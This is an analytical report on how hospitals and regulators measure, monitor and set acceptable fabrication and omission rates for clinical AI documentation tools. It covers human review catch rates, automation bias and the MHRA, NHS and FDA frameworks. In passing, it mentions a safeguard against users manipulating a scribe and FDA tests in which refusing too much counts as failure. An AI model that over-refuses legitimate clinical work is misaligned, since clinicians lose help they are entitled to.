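An error rate measured on a sample applies only to the kind of use the sample came from. Doctors tested SmartGuideline with questions derived from the clinical guidance and drug information it was built on. This was a fair test of its main purpose, but clinicians also ask questions that the guidance doesn't cover, and the tests are much weaker evidence of how well it answers those.

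Small changes in a question's wording also mattered. SmartGuideline could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". A test set written by people who know the guidelines tends to use the guidelines' vocabulary, so it may miss this kind of failure.

Deliberately difficult tests can also mislead. According to the MHRA, two safeguards in TORTUS, a tool that writes notes from recorded consultations, worked in laboratory tests. One removed fabricated content and worked equally well in real consultations. The other stopped users from manipulating the system into doing things outside its purpose, but it had no significant effect in practice because real users weren't trying to do that. The laboratory results alone would have overstated how much the second safeguard helped.

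The best sample is a random selection from actual use, including night shifts and badly written records. Before release, a hospital can get close to this by running the system on live cases without letting staff act on the output, as the TORTUS developers did. The hospital may still want to examine more of the complex cases, where errors do the most harm, but it then has to weight the results by how common each type of case is in actual use. If 10% of cases are complex but make up half of the sample, and the testers find fabrications in 6% of complex cases and 1% of simple ones, the raw average is 3.5%, while the rate in actual use is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%.

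### After a model update

If a developer replaces the underlying model, the 2,400 error-free summaries from the old version are not direct evidence about the new one. Participants in the MHRA's February 2026 workshop considered small changes to a model's instructions relatively low-risk, but thought that switching to a different version of the underlying model would usually need a fuller assessment. They wanted monitoring to begin before any change, to provide a baseline for comparison.

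The most efficient way to compare the two versions is to run both on the same patient records. Some records are harder to summarise, and if the versions were tested on different ones, the new version could look better only because its records were easier.

Small increases in the fabrication rate can add up without any one of them causing alarm. Suppose a hospital accepts any update whose fabrication rate is at most 10% higher than the previous version's. After five such updates, the rate could be 61% higher than at the start (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). Each new version should therefore also meet the original acceptance threshold.

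Test sets go out of date too. If a hospital begins to use the system for children, a test set drawn from adults no longer represents its patients. The workshop participants noted that replacing the set breaks the comparison with earlier results. One solution is to run the current version of the system on both sets before retiring the old one.

The developers of the NHS summarising tool have written such checks into their plan for updates. They monitor fabrications and completeness continuously, and a change can go ahead only if the new version meets the same thresholds. Participants also wanted a defined way to return to the previous version. Going back to working without AI may be harder once a hospital has reorganised its staff around the system.

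### Choosing a threshold for monitoring

The MHRA says a threshold for monitoring a system after release should be both clinically meaningful and statistically detectable. The discharge summaries show that a threshold can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

If software could reliably count every fabrication in a million summaries a year, a rise in the fabrication rate from 2.00% to 2.05% would be statistically detectable. That rise would add 500 fabrications a year and, on the assumptions used earlier, 0.4 serious harms. An alarm triggered by so small a rise would take up staff time for very little benefit.

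A doubling of the residual error from 0.16% to 0.32% would matter far more, since it would raise the number of serious harms from 16 to 32. But if experts rechecked 500 reviewed summaries a month, they would expect to find 0.8 major fabrications a month before the change and 1.6 after it. Finding two in one month would therefore not show that the rate had doubled. Detecting the doubling reliably would take about a year, and the extra harm would already have happened by then.

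The hospitals could get a faster warning by sampling drafts before doctors review them, because errors are more common at that stage. At a fabrication rate of 2%, a monthly sample of 500 drafts would contain about 10 fabrications. An alarm set at 16 or more would go off by chance in about one month in 20. If the rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would have about an 84% chance of going off in any given month.

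A model's error rate can change without an update if the mix of patients changes. Octopath, a system that looks for signs of cancer in tissue images and writes no text, detected about 91% of cases overall, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed. A hospital that saw its fabrication rate jump in winter would need to check whether the model had got worse or the cases had become more complex. If the cases were more complex, restoring an earlier version of the model would not help, but the extra risk to patients would be just as real.

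An alarm on drafts would not go off if doctors began to miss more fabrications. The hospitals would therefore have to measure the doctors' checking separately, for example by having experts recheck drafts already known to contain a fabrication. Among 500 drafts with a major fabrication, the experts would expect to find about 100 that the doctors had missed, enough to notice at once if the number of misses doubled.

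## How far can human review be relied on to catch fabrications?

The discharge-summary example assumes that doctors catch 80% of the major fabrications in AI drafts. Most arguments for tolerating a fabrication rate depend on an estimate like this, because a model that nobody would trust on its own can look acceptable once a professional reads everything it writes. AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, are a typical case. According to *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three scribes in use, people are reassured that a clinician signs every note.

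A signature on an AI-written note shows only that someone accepted it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, 41% said they correct nearly all the notes and 16% said they correct 10% or less. Different tools and patients may explain part of the gap, but a hospital would be guessing if it assumed that both groups catch the same share of fabrications. Lawyers have also signed AI-written briefs without looking up the cases cited in them.

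Calculating a catch rate also requires an agreed list of the errors present. In the scribe audit, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied. A doctor who corrected the same few mistakes would have a much higher catch rate under the most lenient standard than under the strictest. Experiments in which the researchers already know the errors mostly avoid this problem.

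### Experiments with known errors

The experiment closest to the discharge-summary example is also the smallest. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians edited AI drafts of discharge notes. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed it, but the least experienced left it in. With only six reviews of one error, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to more than 99%.

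Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology on multiple-choice questions. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited, and could change their answer. The AI raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. But in 48 of those decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept the right answer in only 31 of the 48 (65%). Ordinary review may well catch fewer errors, because a doctor skimming a draft has not first worked out an answer independently.

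Reviewers can do little better than chance at spotting subtle fabrications. In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) built nearly identical pairs of medical answers with one fact changed, such as a different dose or patients "without" head injuries instead of "with". Three annotators with biomedical training judged a sample of 120 pairs, using a passage retrieved by software to help them. They scored 53.3% on a measure where guessing gets about 50%. The researchers had kept only fabrications that fooled an AI judge, so this was a hard test and the score doesn't estimate how reviewers would do on ordinary drafts. Still, nearly a third of the changes were to numbers and doses, which are the errors a hospital most needs its doctors to notice.

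People are better at finding errors when that is their whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports that contained planted errors, including omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. The reports were not AI drafts, and some of the errors were easier to spot than a plausible wrong dose.

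| Study | Reviewers | Errors | Caught or resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gertz and colleagues | Senior radiologists | Planted in radiology reports | 89% |
| Gertz and colleagues | Other radiologists, including trainees | Planted in radiology reports | 80% |
| *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* | Emergency physicians | One invented procedure | 5 of 6 |
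| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians in dermatology | Wrong AI answers to questions they had got right | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The assumed catch rate of 80% is therefore possible, but it is closer to what proofreaders achieve than to what the physicians in the dermatology study did. Human review has worked better with speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces a wrong word that makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model's errors usually read well.

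### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, makes human review less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

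Reviewers can also become less careful when an AI is right at first. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

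Those radiologists encountered an error in nearly a third of the later cases. In a hospital with a good model, errors would be much rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of things they seldom see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, although the researchers had told them the proportion in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.

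These were students looking at cells, so the 51.1% is weak evidence about doctors reading text. The direction of the effect matters more, and it has also appeared in radiology and airport baggage screening. In the discharge-summary example, one draft in 125 contains a major fabrication, so a doctor who signs ten summaries a day would come across one every two or three weeks. That is far rarer than anything in the cell experiment.

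### Oversight that weakens over time

The MHRA has looked for automation bias in two British hospital systems, using a dashboard called FAMOS that tracks how often staff agree with an AI system. The pilot covered 180 reports on chest X-rays in Leeds and Glasgow. The AI systems read images and wrote no text. Over time, agreement with the AI rose in Glasgow and stayed roughly stable in Leeds.

In its summary, the MHRA says the pilot found "a pattern of over-reliance" at one site, but in its detailed account it calls the results interim and says the change "may suggest" a susceptibility to automation bias. The readers in Glasgow were four trainees who worked irregular hours, including night shifts, while Leeds had one trainee and three radiographers with more than ten years' experience, who all worked nine to five. The MHRA also warns that a single reader could have driven the trend. The cautious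 reading seems right, because agreement alone is a poor measure of over-reliance. A trainee who learns that the AI is usually correct should agree with it more often. To detect undue trust, a hospital needs to know how often staff agree with the AI when it is wrong.

By June 2026 the MHRA had concluded that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control, because people may check a system less closely as they get used to it being right. One example was TORTUS, the consultation scribe, which achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use, meaning that only about 1% of its output was wrong. Participants in the MHRA's workshops thought that users of such a product might stop reading closely, but the programme did not measure a decline.

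The workshops suggested tracking how long reviewers spend on each document and how much they edit. Both are easy to record but hard to interpret. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, physicians revised each document an average of 1.36 times before they had AI help and 1.26 times afterwards. The researchers took the fall as a sign that AI had not added to the work of review. But less careful reading would produce the same fall, and the difference from a control group was not statistically significant. A sudden drop in review time to a few seconds would be a clear warning, but interpreting smaller changes requires a direct test of how many errors reviewers catch.

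Manufacturers may get official guidance on human factors, meaning how people actually use a device. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended that the MHRA provide it. HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, welcomed this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). It has also begun investigating voice technology in hospitals.

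### When a better model makes review worse

If reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, part of the benefit of a better model is lost. Suppose the hospitals switch to a model that fabricates a quarter as often, and 40% of its fabrications are still major:

| Fabrication rate | Share that doctors miss | Major fabrications missed | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 1,600 | 16 |
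| 0.5% | 20% | 400 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.4% | 100% | 1,600 | 16 |

A hospital that assumed its doctors would keep catching 80% of fabrications would expect 4 harms. If they caught only half, there would be 10, still fewer than 16. Patients would nearly always gain from the better model. Once the fabrication rate falls below a fifth of the original, harm falls even if the doctors catch nothing (last row).

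Relying on the old catch rate after the model has changed is risky. One way to reach the hospitals' target of one serious harm per million summaries was to cut the fabrication rate to 0.5% and the share that reviewers miss to 5%. The prevalence effect suggests that making fabrications rarer would make it harder to reduce the share missed. The catch rate therefore needs to be measured again after every large improvement in the model.

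### Why two checks do not multiply

A natural response is to add a second reviewer. But people, like AI checkers, may miss the same errors, so two checks that each miss 20% of major fabrications may let through more than the 4% that independence would give. Suppose half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous abbreviation in the patient's record. Then 10% of all fabrications get past both checks for that reason. Each check also misses, for reasons of its own, another 10% of the total, or one in nine of the remaining 90%. The share that gets past both is

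0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

or about 11%, nearly three times the figure for independent checks. Of the 8,000 major fabrications in the million summaries, about 890 would remain instead of 320. The second check would avert about 7 serious harms a year instead of about 13, which weakens the case for paying for it.

The usefulness of a second reviewer depends on how many of the first reviewer's misses they catch. The second reviewer misses 20% of these fabrications if the checks are independent and about 56% with the shared cause. A hospital can measure this rate directly by giving the second reviewer documents containing fabrications that the first reviewer missed.

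Later reviewers may also miss an error because it is already in the record they check against. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that once a clinician has signed a note, other staff copy, summarise and act on it. If the note contains a wrong dose, a pharmacist who compares the next letter with the record will find that they match. A second check is more useful before signing than after, and most useful if the reviewer works from the original sources.

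People may also defer more to a colleague than to a machine. In breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with those who followed a human. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms. If the same holds for text, a pharmacist might check an AI draft more sceptically than a summary a consultant has approved.

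Adding reviewers can make them miss more fabrications if the majority decides. Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. Each student was wrong about a cancerous cell more than half the time, so the majority was usually wrong too. Letting any one reviewer stop a document avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

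Combining different AI checkers looks more promising. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. Combining systems did not help with the other seven, which were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when systems are combined, so it is unknown how many the full set would raise.

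### Making errors easier to find

People correct fewer errors when correction takes effort, so making AI output easier to verify should help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that having the AI explain its reasoning does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

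Linked sources are the most common aid to reviewers, and the evidence on them is mixed. In the dermatology study, physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's correct one 77% of the time when they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the correct answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported the AI. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. Even so, a hospital should not assume that adding links makes review safer.

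AI checkers are open to the same influence. Kwok and colleagues found that a strong language model scored 91% at detecting one-word fabrications when it had the correct passage, but about 35% when it had the wrong one, which was worse than with no passage. The score rose from 61% to 74% when the software withheld judgement on cases where the passage matched the question poorly and passed them to a person.

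*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines a stricter form of citation, in which the AI must back each clinical claim with a verbatim quotation. The reader no longer has to search a long document for the relevant sentence, and simple software can confirm that the quotation appears in the source. Somebody still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, but for a dose this is easy because it only means comparing two numbers.

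Quotations don't reveal what a draft leaves out. Software that flags content missing from a medical summary is a sensible idea but largely untested. In *CARE* (2026), the share of omissions that clinicians found on their own rose by 9.9 percentage points when they had the flags, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the only participants were three of the study's co-authors.

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than editing its draft by hand, but introduced new errors. A reviewer who corrects a draft this way needs to reread all of it.

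Mixing known mistakes in with real work makes errors less rare for reviewers. Epping and colleagues tested this idea with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. One image in three had a known answer, and participants got immediate feedback on it. The share of cancerous cells among the remaining images stayed at 20%. When the share among the feedback images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, groups of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells with yes-or-no answers, but about 9% when the researchers averaged their probabilities and corrected for people's tendency to guess too low.

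That experiment didn't involve checking text, but a hospital could copy the method by planting a wrong dose in an occasional draft and telling the doctor straight afterwards whether they had caught it. The software would have to remove the planted error before the summary could reach a patient. Planting errors would also measure how often doctors catch them. If doctors caught 80 of 100 planted fabrications, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 71% and 87%. The planted errors would have to be as plausible as the model's own, since doctors who catch every obvious mistake could still miss a believable wrong dose.

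## What rate could medicine accept?

A hospital that knows how many fabrications its doctors miss must still decide how many are too many. Medical device law requires a similar decision for every product and mostly leaves it to the manufacturer.

### Criteria that the manufacturer sets

Manufacturers usually show that they comply with British device law by following technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization's risk standard, ISO 14971, treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Before evaluating any risk, the manufacturer writes down what it will accept. It then lists the ways the product could hurt someone, estimates each risk, adds controls and estimates the remaining, or residual, risk. If a residual risk fails the manufacturer's criteria and no further control is practicable, the product can still go ahead if its medical benefits outweigh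 that risk. Finally, the manufacturer judges all the residual risks together.

The standard leaves the manufacturer to set the acceptable level of risk. The hypothetical discharge-summary tool causes 1.6 serious harms per 100,000 summaries, so it would fail a limit of 1 in 100,000 but easily pass one of 1 in 10,000. However, the manufacturer's criteria must take account of regulations, the concerns of the people affected and the state of the art, which may matter most for AI. If competing tools caused 0.5 harms per 100,000 summaries, a vendor would struggle to defend a limit of 1 in 10,000.

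The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 lists reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as one of several policies a manufacturer may adopt. But under European device law, from which Britain's rules derive, manufacturers cannot use cost as a reason to stop reducing risk.

ISO 14971 also ranks risk controls, with safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and then warnings and training. An instruction to check every AI draft belongs in the last and weakest group. A vendor whose case relies on the doctor's review should therefore first show that it could not have made the model or its automatic checks better.

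### The NHS risk matrix

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two further standards for health software, whether or not the software counts as a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Each requires a clinician to oversee a hazard log and a written safety case. Dividing responsibility this way suits fabrication well, because the vendor knows how often its model fabricates, but only the hospital can find out how often its staff notice the fabrications.

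The guidance for both standards includes a matrix that combines five levels of likelihood with five of severity and gives a risk rating from 1 to 5.

| Rating | What the organisation should do | Closest HSE band |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Treat the risk as unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Remove the hazard or add controls | Unacceptable |
| 3 | Try to reduce the risk, and accept it only if further reduction is impractical | Tolerable if ALARP |
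| 2 | Accept the risk if reducing it further is impractical or would cost more than it is worth | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 1 | Accept the risk | Broadly acceptable |

A rating of 2 allows a safeguard to be rejected because of its cost, but doesn't require that cost to be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, whereas HSE does. A safeguard that cost 1.5 times its benefit would be compulsory under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 2, but optional under a rating of 2.

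The matrix describes likelihood in words, so the rating depends on what the assessor counts. A death or permanent injury to one patient is "major". In the discharge-summary example, serious harm follows about one summary in 62,500, which sounds like a "very low" likelihood and gives a rating of 2. But in a service that produces a million summaries a year, such a harm happens about every three weeks. An assessor who considered the whole year would call that "very high" and give a rating of 5. The same tool could be acceptable or unacceptable, even though both assessors followed the guidance. Anyone who uses the matrix for AI should state the unit and period next to the rating.

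NHS England was reviewing both standards in 2025, so a developer should check which version is in force before relying on these ratings.

### What rates have clinicians found in AI notes?

The best-known study measuring fabrication in clinical notes is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). It introduced CREOLA, a method and software that clinicians use to label errors in AI notes. Several of the researchers worked for TORTUS, the company that makes the consultation scribe. The MHRA adopted CREOLA's distinction between major and minor fabrications for the SmartGuideline tests.

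The researchers tried 18 combinations of instructions and processing steps, and had clinicians compare the resulting notes, sentence by sentence, with the consultation transcripts.

| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences examined | 12,999, in 450 notes | 49,590, in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors judged major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

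The 1.47% fabrication rate is per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain a fabrication. The 84 major fabrications could have affected up to 19% of the notes. A hospital whose model performed like the average of these 18 versions would start with a much higher rate of major fabrications than the 0.8% of drafts assumed in the discharge-summary example.

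Major omissions outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one. The comparison is rough because several sentences in a transcript can concern the same missing fact. Still, a limit on fabrications alone would exclude most of the serious errors in this study.

The averages include versions that the researchers later improved. By changing the instructions and the workflow, they reduced major errors below the rates that earlier studies reported for notes written by people. That is encouraging, but the earlier studies had different patients and defined errors differently. Each version also produced only about 25 notes, so even if one had made no major fabrications, its true rate could still have been as high as 11% of notes.

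Newer figures from real use are similar when expressed per note. In live consultations, 1.1% of TORTUS's output was wrong. If that is a share of sentences, and a note has 29 sentences, about 27% of notes would contain an error. The 2026 audit of three scribes in use found a verified failure in at least 28% of notes. The figures are this close partly by luck, since a failure in the audit need not be a fabrication. But both suggest that current scribes could not meet a standard of "no errors in any note", and that any workable limit has to apply to major errors that remain after review.

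### No-go areas, caution zones and safe zones

The participants in the MHRA's February 2025 workshop, whose views are not MHRA policy, wanted the limit to depend on the use. Some of them suggested three tiers:

| Tier | Uses | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No-go area | Those where an error could have severe consequences | No use without human oversight |
| Caution zone | Clinical documentation and summaries | Close human supervision |
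| Safe zone | Administrative support, help with clinical research, patient engagement | No specific condition |

The top two tiers are hard to tell apart, because both allow AI with a human in charge. "No-go" rules out only autonomous use, so it is weaker than HSE's unacceptable band, in which the activity normally has to stop. The participants considered fabrications especially dangerous in diagnosis and emergency care, but a doctor could still use AI there under this scheme.

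The safe zone also covers a wider range of tasks than it seems to. "Patient engagement" could mean a reminder about a flu jab or a conversation with someone who has chest pain. Even a fabrication that looks harmless can get into the patient's record, and participants worried about how this would affect later care and research that uses those records.

The workshop's suggested acceptance threshold would be fixed before approval, monitored afterwards, and used alongside the tiers. Participants did not propose a figure, and did not want a percentage alone to decide whether a system was acceptable. They also suggested scoring the fabrications' clinical relevance, their consequences, and how much features such as linked sources help users notice them. Experts would then interpret the numbers. Participants also wanted manufacturers to publish their fabrication and omission rates, and the conditions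 in which each is more likely. This would help a hospital more than a single average would, because it could compare those conditions with its own patients.

Participants considered ISO 14971 a useful foundation but wanted guidance on judging the severity and frequency of fabrications. They also pointed out that many clinicians don't know they can report faulty software through the Yellow Card scheme, which is best known for side effects of medicines. If users don't report fabrications, monitoring after release has to rely on checking samples.

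### The FDA's grid

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a more detailed scheme, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency has not said whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The risks it covers include fabrications that look authentic to users, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

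The paper places each function of a product on a grid. One axis is what the function does. At the lowest level, it only gives information, such as a heart disease risk score. At the next three levels, it directs someone towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software doesn't act on it. An AI that independently prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that independently started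 clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it count as less directive. The agency would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions. It would count sending too many people to hospital as an error, as well as sending too few. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes how sending too few delays care, while sending too many wastes resources, makes patients anxious and eventually erodes their trust.

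*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971. Greater autonomy makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm, because people check less of what the software does, and the consequence axis corresponds to severity. The comparison is helpful, but incomplete. Autonomy roughly represents the share of errors that people miss, and consequence represents what a missed error does, but the grid leaves out the fabrication rate. Two insulin advisers, one wrong in 5% of answers and the other in 0.05%, would have the same position. The grid can therefore show how much evidence a product needs, but not whether the product is good enough.

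Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much testing each region of the grid would require, or how the regions relate to the existing legal classes of device. The FDA also doesn't settle which software counts as a device, so some AI scribes may fall outside the scheme. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later.

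### As good as which doctor?

The FDA is considering tests that resemble the way medicine qualifies its doctors. A product would first take a kind of examination, on up to ten subjects. Several bear directly on fabrication:

- whether the product sounds confident when the evidence is contested or out of date
- whether it gets doses right for a patient's weight and kidney function, and notices implausible values
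- whether its answers hold up when somebody rephrases the question or asks it again
- whether it stays within its intended scope, where refusing too much also counts as a failure

Testers would examine the finished product, not just the underlying model. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, perhaps by running the product on old cases or silently alongside real care, or by using actors as patients. Only some products would need a full clinical study.

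The manufacturer would have to set its methods and acceptance criteria before testing. Anyone grading the answers, and any AI grader, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. These rules are sound because they stop a company from choosing a threshold that its product has just passed, but they don't set the threshold. Lenz objects that the FDA's paper does not discuss what manufacturers should base their acceptance criteria on, which is arguably the first question to answer.

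The closest answer is a comparison with doctors. In a passage quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing a product with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The test might then be whether the product does at least as well on the same task.

The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose five doctors, working alone, get 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 3% and 6% of doses wrong. The median doctor is wrong 1% of the time, but the average is 2.3%, because the two weakest doctors make most of the mistakes. An AI that was wrong 1.5% of the time would do worse than the median doctor, but replacing all five doctors with it would prevent about a third of the errors. It would probably compare even less well with a panel, because colleagues who discuss a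 case can correct one another. A regulator trying to reduce overall harm to patients would compare the AI with the average. Comparing it with the median or a panel protects the better doctors' patients from getting worse care.

The FDA also asks whether the doctor in the comparison should be a generalist or a specialist, and whether to test the AI alone or together with its user. The pair is the right thing to test when a doctor must approve the AI's output, since only errors that get past both reach the patient. A product that talks directly to patients may have no second check.

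Whichever doctor the FDA chose, matching that doctor would be only a minimum under ALARP, as with any comparison with existing practice.

### Disagreements over the FDA's paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments that gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

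One dispute is about who is responsible for errors. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is strong for the fabrication rate, which a hospital can rarely study as well as the developer can. It is weaker for doctors' review of drafts, because a developer can't control whether a hospital gives them two minutes or ten to read one, so some of the responsibility has to stay with the hospital.

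Business groups worry more about the grid. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes as a way to think about risk. But it doesn't want a product's position to determine its legal class or its route to approval, and it finds the line between informing and directing too vague for two reviewers to apply in the same way. It also warns that if a small change in wording moved a product into a category with far heavier duties, companies would design products to stay out of that category rather than to reduce the risk. HSE's bands also have boundaries, but within the middle band the duty grows gradually with the risk. A regulator could treat the FDA's grid in the same way.

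Tools that patients use directly are more contentious. The FDA may rank them as higher risk because patients are less able to recognise an error. The Chamber objects to any such presumption, arguing that a tool which helps a patient prepare for an appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. Both positions have merit, because the risk depends on whether someone competent sees the output before anyone acts on it. If a doctor would catch 80% of wrong doses and a patient none, the same model would do five times as much harm when the patient uses it. Most of that difference disappears if the patient takes the answer to a doctor first. The MHRA's workshop went further than the Chamber and placed all patient engagement in the safe zone, which seems too generous.

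The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which could imply that software has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks that show where a product is and isn't reliable. This approach is better for setting a fabrication rate, because a product that scored 95% across ten subjects could still be unsafe if most of its errors concerned doses.

The same groups had already disagreed about monitoring. In an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in use, patients asked for stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies opposed new requirements, according to Healthcare Dive.

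### Can monitoring make up for weaker evidence?

That older argument matters because the FDA now asks whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after release. The monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for gradual decline in performance. The FDA also asks whether AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

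Innolitics, which has a commercial interest in the exchange, strongly favours it. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data gathered after release to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

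How well monitoring can replace early testing depends on how common the errors are. Suppose a manufacturer tests 300 outputs and finds no major fabrication, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. The product then handles 10,000 cases a month, and clinicians review a random 500 of them. If the true rate is 1%, they will almost certainly find at least one fabrication in the first month, but about 100 patients will have been affected by then. If the rate is 0.1%, about ten patients a month will be affected, and the reviewers will find nothing in about 60% of months. Monitoring can therefore replace some early testing where errors are fairly common and mostly harmless, but it is a poor substitute where a rare error can kill, as in stroke treatment.

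Britain may reduce this problem by limiting how widely a new product is used at first. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up through the MHRA, published its recommendations in September 2026. Its call for evidence the previous winter received 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents did not think the current rules were sufficient.

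The Commission recommends staged authorisation, in which a new model would start under close supervision and tight restrictions and receive fuller authorisation once it had performed safely in real use. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, a government announcement, compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. According to HTN, the first users would be healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI, with additional risk controls while they gathered evidence. The Commission also wants manufacturers to report more regularly on how their products perform.

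In the discharge-summary example, a first stage could provide the 2,400 error-free summaries that the hospitals needed to support their target rate. A few hospitals would use the tool, and a second clinician would check each of the first 2,400 summaries against the records. If the true rate were 1%, the checkers would find about 24 fabrications and could correct them before anyone acted on them. Unrestricted release with the same monitoring would expose far more patients before anyone knew the rate. Someone would still have to set the pass mark for this stage.

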